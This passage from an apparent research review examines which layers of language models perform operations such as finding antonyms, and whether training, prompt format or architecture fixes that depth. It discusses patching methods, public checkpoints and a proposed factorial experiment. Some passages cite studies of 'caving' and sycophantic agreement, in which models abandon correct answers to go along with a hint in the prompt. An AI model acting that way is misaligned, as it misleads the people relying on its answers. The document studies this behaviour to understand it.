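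To find the cause, the researchers trained two weak models to imitate the layer-5 activations of a strong one, which raised the weak models' accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the strong model's outputs instead left accuracy at 0.07. The seeds had therefore produced representations of different quality. Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone was responsible. When the researchers recombined the two for ten seeds, a seed's original score barely predicted how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other initial weights.

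This experiment reads every model at layer 5, so it does not show that changing the seed moves an operation to a different layer. A smaller test compared layers in Pythia models on a task that required combining two facts, such as the city where a person lives and the country that city is in. In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, imitating a stronger seed at layer 20 or 22 clearly beat a control in which the model imitated its own earlier activations, but at layer 16 it added little. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, imitation helped at layer 10 but not at layer 2, though the imitation strength was also twice as high at layer 10.

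Yang and Park conclude that the transferable representation is in the deep layers of both models. That fits their results, but the activations at layer 20 include everything that earlier layers have added to the residual stream. The useful part could have arisen in a much earlier layer and become easy to transfer only in later layers.

### Formal logic before language

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an unusual start to training has lasting effects. They trained four models with the same architecture on the same English text, about 100 billion tokens. Before that, they trained one model on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, and two others on a similar amount of bracket sequences or simple algorithms such as sorting. The fourth started directly with English.

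At the end of training, the logic model's layers fell into more distinct groups than the other models' layers did. Its middle layers (roughly 4 to 9) also differed more from the English-only model's than the bracket and algorithm models' middle layers did. This suggests that the kind of early data matters, not just the additional training.

This shows that training affects how the layers divide up, but not yet that it affects where an operation happens, because a layer can represent texts differently and still perform the same step. The main comparison also has only one run per condition, and the check with three seeds stopped at 10 billion tokens. The seeds agreed closely at that point, so chance is unlikely to explain a large difference, but they could still have diverged with more training.

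### Circuits followed through pretraining

Researchers can also hold the recipe and the seed fixed and vary only the amount of training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges et al., 2024), an early study of this kind, traced circuits at many checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of its tasks relies on successor heads, which turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Thursday" into "Friday". Finding the next item is a semantic operation, like finding an antonym.

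In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers numbered from 0, the main successor head was in layer 5 for most of training. Towards the end, that head lost its successor behaviour while a head in layer 11 showed more of it, and the model's performance on the task did not fall. If the second head took over from the first, the operation moved by half the depth of the network with no change in the architecture, the type of data or the prompts.

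The timing makes a takeover plausible but doesn't prove it. The successor score measures how a head behaves in a separate test, and both heads could have had other functions in the circuit. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may keep performance stable when heads change, but they don't establish the mechanism.

They also found that the overall method of solving a task stayed the same. For indirect object identification, the model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and then copies the other name. One head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, yet the three steps remained. This finding is based on how much of each step passes through heads of the expected type, whichever layers they are in, so the measure would stay high even if every head of one type were replaced by a similar head elsewhere. Circuits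 were more stable in the larger models, so results from Pythia-160M may overstate how much operations move in models of current size.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found similar turnover in three models that process each token with about a billion parameters. Xu tracked induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B". Each head's score is its attention to the right token divided by the attention that token would receive if the head spread its attention evenly. A head with a score of at least 50 counts as an induction head.

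| Model | Early induction heads that faded | Heads that gained the behaviour later |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | layer 5 (from 164 to about 50) | layer 7 (to 113) |
| OLMo 1B | none | layer 12 (from 1 to 56) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | layer 7 (from 165 to 3), layer 6 (from 156 to 1) | layer 9 (from 25 to 165) |

The sets of induction heads at the beginning and end had a Jaccard index of about 0.3 in each model. Where heads faded, their replacements were a few layers deeper, but the shift was only partial. Pythia's strongest head, in layer 4, kept its role throughout, and OLMoE's final set included a head in layer 5. In OLMo, the overlap was low only because new heads joined the set, and no early ones dropped out.

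Attention scores also overstate the turnover. Xu switched off the heads that had lost the induction pattern and found that some still contributed to the task. These heads had switched to detecting repeated tokens, an earlier step of the same operation. Others had become attention sinks, which attend almost entirely to the first token of the text, and switching them off did not hurt performance on the task.

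No head in the first two layers became an attention sink at any checkpoint in any of the three models, even after trillions of training tokens in two of them. Xu attributes this to the architecture, because the first layers have not yet gathered much context. The explanation is reasonable, but results from three models trained on similar objectives don't rule out that a different training method would produce sinks there.

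The attention head that matters most for an operation can change during training while the layer stays the same. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended to the adjective before "lamb". Disabling one did most damage early in training, while disabling the other did more damage later. Similar changes could have gone undetected in the layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical for mathematics before and after post-training, because ablating a whole layer does not distinguish between its heads.

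### Training a model to answer in fewer layers

Some training methods push useful computation towards earlier layers so that a model can skip the later ones and run faster. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) began by applying the logit lens to every layer of an ordinary Llama 1 7B model as it wrote a short program. On average, the model needed 23.45 of its 32 layers to settle on a token. Even the word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32. The word "range" ranked first at layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. It would therefore be assigned to layer 7 if a token only had to reach first place, but to a layer near 26 if it had to stay there.

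Their training method has two parts. Layer dropout randomly skips layers during training. If $g_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, counting from 0, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + M_\ell\, g_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad P(M_\ell = 0) = p_{\max}\big(2^{\ell/(L-1)} - 1\big)$$

In a 32-layer model with $p_{\max} = 0.2$, the method never skips the first layer, skips layer 16 about 9% of the time and skips the last layer 20% of the time. When a model is trained from scratch, the method also increases these rates gradually. The model can't rely on a late layer that is often skipped, so training should favor finishing useful work in earlier layers.

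The other part is an early-exit loss, which rewards correct predictions from every layer:

$$J = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} w_\ell\, \text{CE}\big(\text{LogitLens}(h_{\ell+1}),\, y\big), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 1$$

Here $y$ is the correct next token, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and the weights $w_\ell$ increase with depth. This loss trains the model to produce correct logit-lens readings at every layer. Elhoushi and colleagues report that the combined training makes predictions from early layers more accurate. It also makes text generation up to 2.16 times as fast when the early layers draft several tokens and the later layers check them. Applying the loss to all layers at every step made the final layer less accurate, so they apply it to only some layers at a time.

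*Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) compared models pretrained with and without layer dropout. The model trained without dropout predicted text significantly worse if it stopped even one layer early. Models trained with dropout predicted almost as well without several of their last layers, and higher dropout rates gave better predictions whichever layer the model stopped at. Dropout that started high and decreased during training gave the lowest loss for the full model. It also worked about as well for early exits as a constant rate, so a change early in training had lasting effects, as with the logic derivations.

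These results are good evidence that training can change the layer at which an answer becomes readable, but weaker evidence that it changes where the model finds the answer. For example, an ordinary 32-layer model might find "cold" at layer 15 but store it in a form that the output matrix can't use until layer 28. Early-exit training could make that answer readable at layer 20 without moving the antonym step from layer 15. If a model loses nothing by stopping at layer 20, it must have finished all the work needed for its predictions by then, but an ordinary model may also have finished that work by layer 20 without making the result readable.

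A tuned lens could partly distinguish these possibilities because it corrects for differences in how layers store information. If the lens decoded "cold" at the same depth in both models, early-exit training would probably have changed only the form in which the answer is stored. If it decoded "cold" several layers earlier in the early-exit model, patching the state at "hot" could test whether the antonym step had also moved.

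## An experiment that would separate training from prompt

Most comparisons between a base model and its chat version change both the training and the prompt format. The base model reads plain text, while the chat model reads the same request between chat markers. If the chat model finds antonyms several layers later, either its training or the markers could be responsible.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied "caving", in which a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one ("I think the answer is B"). They reset the attention output of one layer at a time to its value without the hint and measured how much caving disappeared. The layer where the reset reduced caving most was the same before and after post-training in three of five model pairs, but in Qwen 2.5 7B it was layer 19 in one version and layer 24 in the other.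 The base models read plain text and the post-trained models read chat markers, so this five-layer difference could come from post-training or from the prompt format.

Researchers often accept the confound because base models work poorly with chat markers. In a pilot for *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), a base model gave usable answers about 5% of the time with a chat template and about 50% of the time as plain completion. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish with chat markers. Both papers note that their comparisons therefore mix post-training with format. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses the same phrasing for base and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but only the tuned model gets chat markers. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads had more than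 twice as much effect in that model as in the base model, and the markers could account for some of the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher measures the relative depth at which both models find antonyms, testing each one in both prompt formats. The numbers below are invented.

| | Plain text | Chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Chat model | 0.42 | 0.60 |

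The usual comparison uses only the base model on plain text and the chat model with markers. It gives a difference of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, or about six layers in a 32-layer model. The other two cells show where this difference comes from. Let $y_{c,f}$ be the depth for checkpoint $c$ and format $f$. The training effect is the same in both formats:

$$y_{\text{chat,plain}} - y_{\text{base,plain}} = 0.42 - 0.40 = 0.02$$

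$$y_{\text{chat,markers}} - y_{\text{base,markers}} = 0.60 - 0.58 = 0.02$$

The format effect is 0.18 in both models (0.58 − 0.40 in the base model and 0.60 − 0.42 in the chat model). The interaction, which is the difference between the two training effects, is 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. The markers therefore account for nine tenths of the apparent training effect.

Now suppose that the base model finds antonyms at 0.41 with chat markers, and the other three values stay the same. The usual comparison still gives 0.20. But the training effect is now 0.02 on plain text and 0.19 with markers, so the interaction is

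$$(0.60 - 0.41) - (0.42 - 0.40) = 0.17$$

Chat markers hardly affect the base model. Post-training taught the model to treat prompts with these markers differently, but hardly changed how it handles plain text.

The two versions of the example differ only in the base model's chat-marker cell, so an experiment without that cell can't tell them apart. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, used the other three cells to study disclaimers like "I'm just an AI" in eight pairs of models. The disclaimer rate was 12% in base models, 36% in instruction-tuned models without a chat template and 53% with one. The template added 17 percentage points in tuned models, but these figures can't show whether it would do the same in base models.

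*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) shows that all four cells are feasible, at least for behaviour. Its prompts end with the beginning of a data field, so even a base model only has to fill in a decision. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also filled all four cells when they measured caving. These are their results for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Plain text | Chat markers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.5% | 2.0% |
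| Instruction-tuned model | 25.1% | 37.3% |

Post-training seems to reduce caving by 45 percentage points on plain text and increase it by 35 points with chat markers. The usual comparison would show a decrease of 33 points. The interaction is too large to ignore, but its size is uncertain because the two columns cover different questions. Each column includes only the questions that both models answered correctly without the hint, which left 207 on plain text and 51 with chat markers.

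### The full design

One operation in one pair of models can't support a general conclusion. A fuller experiment would cross five factors, testing every combination of their levels:

| Factor | Possible levels |
|---|---|
| Operation | antonym, capital, past tense, next item in a sequence |
| Format | sentence, code notation, instruction or examples, each with and without chat markers |
| Token position | last token of the input word, of the request and of the whole prompt |
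| Checkpoint | base, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning |
| Seed | three training runs |

This gives 4 × 8 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 depths for each method. With 50 pairs of words per combination and 32 layers, patching would take about 1.8 million runs, but each run only processes a short prompt and produces one token.

The depth itself needs a definition that works in every cell. *Test, then Route* (2026) uses a suitable patching score. Let the donor prompt ask for the opposite of "hot" and the recipient prompt for the opposite of "tall", and let $D$ be the logit of "cold" minus the logit of "short". After copying the donor's state at layer $\ell$ into the recipient, the recovery is

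$$R_\ell = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}$$

The depth at the last token could be the first layer at which $R_\ell$ reaches 0.5, divided by the number of layers. The depth at the input word would be the last such layer, divided the same way. Both depths only mark a transfer of information, so a second pair of prompts should vary the request instead of the word.

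*Test, then Route* counts a changed answer only if the two valid answers together have a probability of at least 0.30 after patching, because a patch can change the answer just by damaging the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring a patch's effect by logit difference, partly because this can reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

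### Dividing up the variation

Write $o$, $f$, $p$, $c$ and $s$ for the operation, format, position, checkpoint and seed. Each measured depth is then a sum of contributions:

$$y_{ofpcs} = \mu + O_o + F_f + P_p + C_c + S_s + (FC)_{fc} + (OF)_{of} + (PF)_{pf} + (CS)_{cs} + \dots + \varepsilon_{ofpcs}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, a single letter is the average effect of one factor, and a pair of letters is an interaction. The dots stand for the remaining interactions, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise, which requires at least two independent sets of words per cell to estimate. If every cell has the same number of measurements, the total squared variation splits into separate parts:

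$$\sum (y - \mu)^2 = SS_O + SS_F + SS_P + SS_C + SS_S + SS_{FC} + \dots + SS_\varepsilon$$

Dividing each part by the total gives its share. For the two invented examples, the shares are:

| Base model with chat markers | Format | Training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.41 | 33.1% | 40.4% | 26.5% |

The second row appears to show large separate effects of format and training because each average effect includes the one unusual cell, the chat model with markers. The format moved the base model by only 0.01, and training moved the plain-text result by only 0.02. A study should therefore report the differences within each row and column of the original table as well as the shares.

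The shares also depend on the levels that researchers choose. Eight near-identical paraphrases and four very different checkpoints will tend to give training a larger share, whatever the model does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) allows a comparison on a single scale. It traced the circuits through which a low or high number in the prompt pulls a model's answer. Base and instruction-tuned versions shared 64–66% of their top edges, while the circuits for low and high numbers within one model shared 66–71%. By that measure, instruction tuning changed the circuits slightly more than this small prompt change did.

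Each factor also needs enough levels. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI, using three prompts. Three were too few for an informative statistical test when Laubrock treated them as a random sample of possible wordings. Still, moving the question in front of the text changed the estimated effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, compared with an average effect size of 0.43 (both in units of $d'$, a measure of how well the answers separate the two kinds of text). Only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text collection showed a decline after post-training with all three prompts.

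### Controls

Accuracy should be equal in every cell, so that a weak signal isn't mistaken for an operation happening in a later layer. The simplest way to do this is to keep only words that every model gets right in every format. This can leave a very small set of easy words. In four of the six pairs that Gupta, Zhang and Jin tested with chat markers, only 31 to 51 questions remained.

Another option is to put a few conversations before the request to help the base model use the markers. Eight ordinary exchanges raised the accuracy of base Llama 3.1 8B with chat markers from 3% to 25%, and the share of hinted prompts on which it gave the hinted answer from 23% to 62%. The added text is therefore itself a change of format and belongs in every cell, even those that don't need it.

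The expected answers should also be the same tokens in every format. The model may write "cold" with a leading space after a sentence and without one after an equals sign, and these are usually different tokens. Laubrock adds up the probabilities of both spellings. The choice of which tokens to count can affect the results. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin also counted tokens that join a bracket to an answer letter, two of their differences between checkpoints shrank by a quarter to a third. Scoring every cell the same way, either by likelihood or by generation, removes another source of false differences.

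Chat markers add tokens after the request, so the last token of a chat prompt is usually part of a marker rather than the word "is". It helps to compare tokens with the same role, and to add neutral text to the plain prompt so that both versions have the same number of tokens after the input word.

Layer numbers also need careful checking. The documentation for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes an error in which the code recorded the vector entering a layer instead of the one leaving it. The result belonged to the neighbouring layer, but its similarity to the correct one was 0.96, so the discrepancy looked like noise. If two models were run through different software, such an error could be mistaken for a one-layer training effect.

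Each cell also needs a split-half baseline for its depth. At least two methods should agree on any shift in depth, because steering and the logit lens gave very different layers in Nadaf's models.

The experiment also needs a case where the right result is known. The small models trained on two rules show that circuit tracing can detect separate mechanisms, but they don't test whether a method measures depth correctly. One simple test is to insert two layers that add nothing to the residual stream near the bottom of a model. The measurements should then show everything above them moving up by exactly two layers. If the experiment finds no effect, the report should include the smallest shift it could have detected. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a similar figure for their transfer test, which had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

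### Patching between formats

Measured depths can agree or differ for many reasons, so the experiment also needs interventions. One is to copy a state from a prompt in one format into a prompt in the other, within the same model. The donor prompt could be "The opposite of hot is" and the recipient "antonym(tall) =". If the model then outputs "cold" for the recipient prompt, it has used the donor's state.

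Copying only between equal layers would miss cases where the prompt format moves the same steps to different layers. Let $R(\ell \to \ell')$ be the recovery when the donor's state from layer $\ell$ replaces the recipient's state at layer $\ell'$. $R$ should be highest at $\ell' = \ell$ if the model performs the same steps at the same depth in both formats, and at $\ell' = \ell + 5$ if the code format delays every step by five layers. In the second invented example, the best offset between plain text and chat markers would be about six layers for the chat model and close to zero for the base model.

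States pass through the residual stream with little change, so many neighbouring offsets may work almost equally well. Copying between two prompts in the same format shows how wide this range normally is. A failed copy is harder to interpret, because the two formats might represent the same information differently. A linear map fitted on other words could translate between them, but a flexible enough map might also perform part of the operation, as a tuned lens might.

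### Patching between base and chat models

*Weight Patching* (2026) defines a second kind of patching, in which two versions of a model process one identical input and an activation from one replaces its counterpart in the other:

$$s\big(x \mid \text{base model},\ \text{do}(h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,p} := h^{\text{chat}}_{\ell,p})\big)$$

When two models exchange states on the same prompt, any change in the output comes from the difference in their weights. This works well for behaviour that training has changed. But both models usually give "cold" as the antonym of "hot", so exchanging states on that one prompt would have no visible effect. For antonyms, the donor and recipient prompts should therefore contain different words in the same format. Patching within each model provides the baseline.

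Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used this kind of patching to fill a 2 × 2 table inside the network. One factor is whether the state entering a late layer comes from the base model ($U_B$) or its post-trained version ($U_D$). The other is which model supplies the remaining layers ($L_B$ or $L_D$). At the first token where the two models disagree, let $Y$ be the logit of the post-trained model's choice minus that of the base model's choice. The effect of replacing the late layers is

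$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

and the interaction is $\mathcal{C} = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. A value near zero means that the new late layers work equally well with the old early ones. A positive value means that they work better with the early layers they were trained with.

| Post-trained models | After the base model's early layers | After their own early layers | Interaction |
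|---|---|---|---|
| Five instruction-tuned models (average) | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| OpenMath2, on mathematics | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers improve the base model's choice of token even without its own early layers, whereas instruction tuning seems to have changed early and late layers together. The interaction between early and late layers was positive in all five instruction-tuned models wherever Zhou divided the network, from 40% of depth to the last layer. It was largest at 50% and declined gradually after that, so it doesn't identify a single layer. It was also measured only on tokens where the base and tuned models disagree, so it provides little evidence about an operation that both perform.

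Dalton's comparison of two Olmo 3 checkpoints on addition includes a useful control. Dalton patched states between the checkpoints and subtracted the effect of transferring a state for the same problem, which measures the disruption caused by crossing checkpoints. The interaction was close to zero at both layers selected for the test. This is limited evidence that processing was unchanged, because the patch favoured the expected digit in only 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete expected answer.

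Patching one position at a time can show which part of the prompt carries a training effect. Laubrock exchanged states between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. From layer 14 onwards, the states after the text to be judged carried the difference between versions in both models, and the states of the text itself carried none of it. Below layer 14, the text's states carried up to 64% of the difference in Apertus but had no effect in OLMo 2. An experiment limited to the middle layers would have missed this contrast between the two models.

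Hybrids of two checkpoints can behave unlike either of them. An Apertus hybrid with its first eight layers from the fine-tuned version and the rest from the base model scored a $d'$ of −0.50 on textbook summaries, while the base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. On judging simple facts, a task that training had barely affected, hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the original models' range. But the models were good at that task and close to chance on the summaries, where small disturbances can more easily change the result. A better control would be a difficult task on which training had not changed performance.

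Exchanging less of the state may cause less disruption. Gupta, Zhang and Jin exchanged only the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, using identical prompts. In both OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B, this moved each checkpoint 61–73% of the way towards the other's response to hints. Exchanging random sets of six layers that avoided the heads known to matter moved it less than 30% of the way. In Tulu, however, random sets that included layer 17 worked about as well as the chosen six, so the change may also act through that layer.

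*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps the keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens. Researchers can limit the swap to parts of the prompt, which would help explain an interaction like the one in the second example. If post-training changed how the model processes the markers, giving the chat model the base model's keys and values at the marker positions should move the antonym step back to an earlier layer.

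### Training matched models on different formats

Released chat models differ from their base models in many ways, so a controlled experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same word pairs and answers, for the same number of steps. The requests would be in plain text only for one copy, with chat markers only for another, and in both forms for a third. The experiment would then test each copy on new words in every format, including formats absent from its fine-tuning data.

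Zhou ran an experiment close to this with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two fine-tuned versions of each model learned to give identical answers as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version was trained with ordinary instructions and the other with invented codes such as "DAX". The codes raised the interaction $\mathcal{C}$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama, and it increased for all three seeds in both models. The form of the request during training can therefore change how early and late layers depend on each other, even when the answers are the same.

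This effect varied widely with the seed, from 3.05 to 9.50 logits in Qwen. Zhou also tested each version only with the kind of request it was trained on, so the results combine the effects of training on a format and being tested in it. Testing every version on every format would separate the two.

The scoring also caused a problem. Zhou first compared each correct token with the base model's strongest alternative under the same prompt, but that alternative was the same for both kinds of request in only 2 of 468 cases. A corrected version used the same alternative for both.

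It would also help to train a version on the chat format with a task other than antonyms, to test whether familiarity with the markers is enough to change which layer handles antonyms. Laubrock used a similar control in a training study on OLMo 2 7B, where one version saw the same texts in the same layout but answered an unrelated question. Familiarity may well be enough, because Gupta, Zhang and Jin found that fine-tuning base Llama on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none containing hints, raised caving with chat markers to at least the level of a fully fine-tuned model. The training data for the plain-text version must therefore contain no chat examples, and researchers should check whether the base model's pretraining data already did.

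Pretraining may have determined which layers handle antonyms before fine-tuning starts, so the experiment also needs small models trained from scratch. Some would be trained on antonyms in plain sentences, some on antonyms in code notation, and some on both. For the models trained on both, some word pairs could appear in only one format. If such a model gives the right antonym for those pairs in the other format, patching can show whether it uses the same layers for both formats.

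### Predictions

Here, training determines the layer if the layer changes with the training data or objective but not with the format of the test prompt. The prompt determines the layer if a given format has the same effect on it in every trained model. Architecture determines the layer if models of the same design use the same layer regardless of training or prompt format.

| Test | Training fixes the layer | Prompt fixes the layer | Architecture fixes the layer |
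|---|---|---|---|
| Base and chat models in both formats | models differ equally in both formats | formats differ equally in both models | all four cells agree |
| Patching between formats in one model | equal layers work best | an offset works best | equal layers work best |
| Patching between base and chat models in one format | an offset works best | equal layers work best | equal layers work best |
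| Fine-tuning on different formats | the versions differ in every test format | all versions show the same difference between test formats | no difference |
| Training from scratch with new data or a new objective | the layer moves more than between seeds | the layer moves only with the test format | the layer stays the same |

If post-training teaches a model to treat one format differently, the results will fit none of these columns. One cell of the 2 × 2 table will differ from the other three. Patching between formats will need a layer offset only in the chat model, and patching between models will need an offset only when the prompt has chat markers. In the fine-tuning experiment, the layer that handles the operation will depend on whether the training data included the test format.

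If pretraining determines which layer handles the operation, the first four tests would make this look like an effect of architecture, because all of their models share the same pretraining. Only training models from scratch can separate the two effects. If the layer varies with the random seed but not with the data or objective, the architecture allows several solutions and the seed determines which one the model learns.

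### Models with public checkpoints

Most of these measurements are possible with models that anyone can download. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every stage of post-training, along with the data and code. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters.

| Model | Public checkpoints | Best use |
|---|---|---|
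| OLMo 2 7B | base, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | the basic design, stage by stage |
| OLMo 3 7B | pretraining checkpoints and three separate lines of post-training | different post-training from one base |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | base and four stages of post-training | a second developer's recipe |
| Tulu 3 8B | three stages of post-training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B | comparison with Meta's own chat model |
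| Instella-MoE | every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning | a different architecture |
| Pythia | pretraining checkpoints, with additional seeds for several sizes | variation between seeds |

OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5 are an especially useful pair because switching between reasoning and direct answers is a training difference in OLMo 3 and a format difference in Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 has a reasoning version and a conversational version trained from the same base model, and a third version trained from that base with reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning. In Apertus 1.5, a setting in the chat template turns reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

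Running these models takes less compute than training them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested 32 base checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, its three post-trained versions and 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M without training anything. None of the models in the table combines several pretraining seeds with a full set of post-training stages. The most practical substitute is to fine-tune the existing Pythia seeds on each format, which would allow the full comparison in small models before anyone trains a large one several times.
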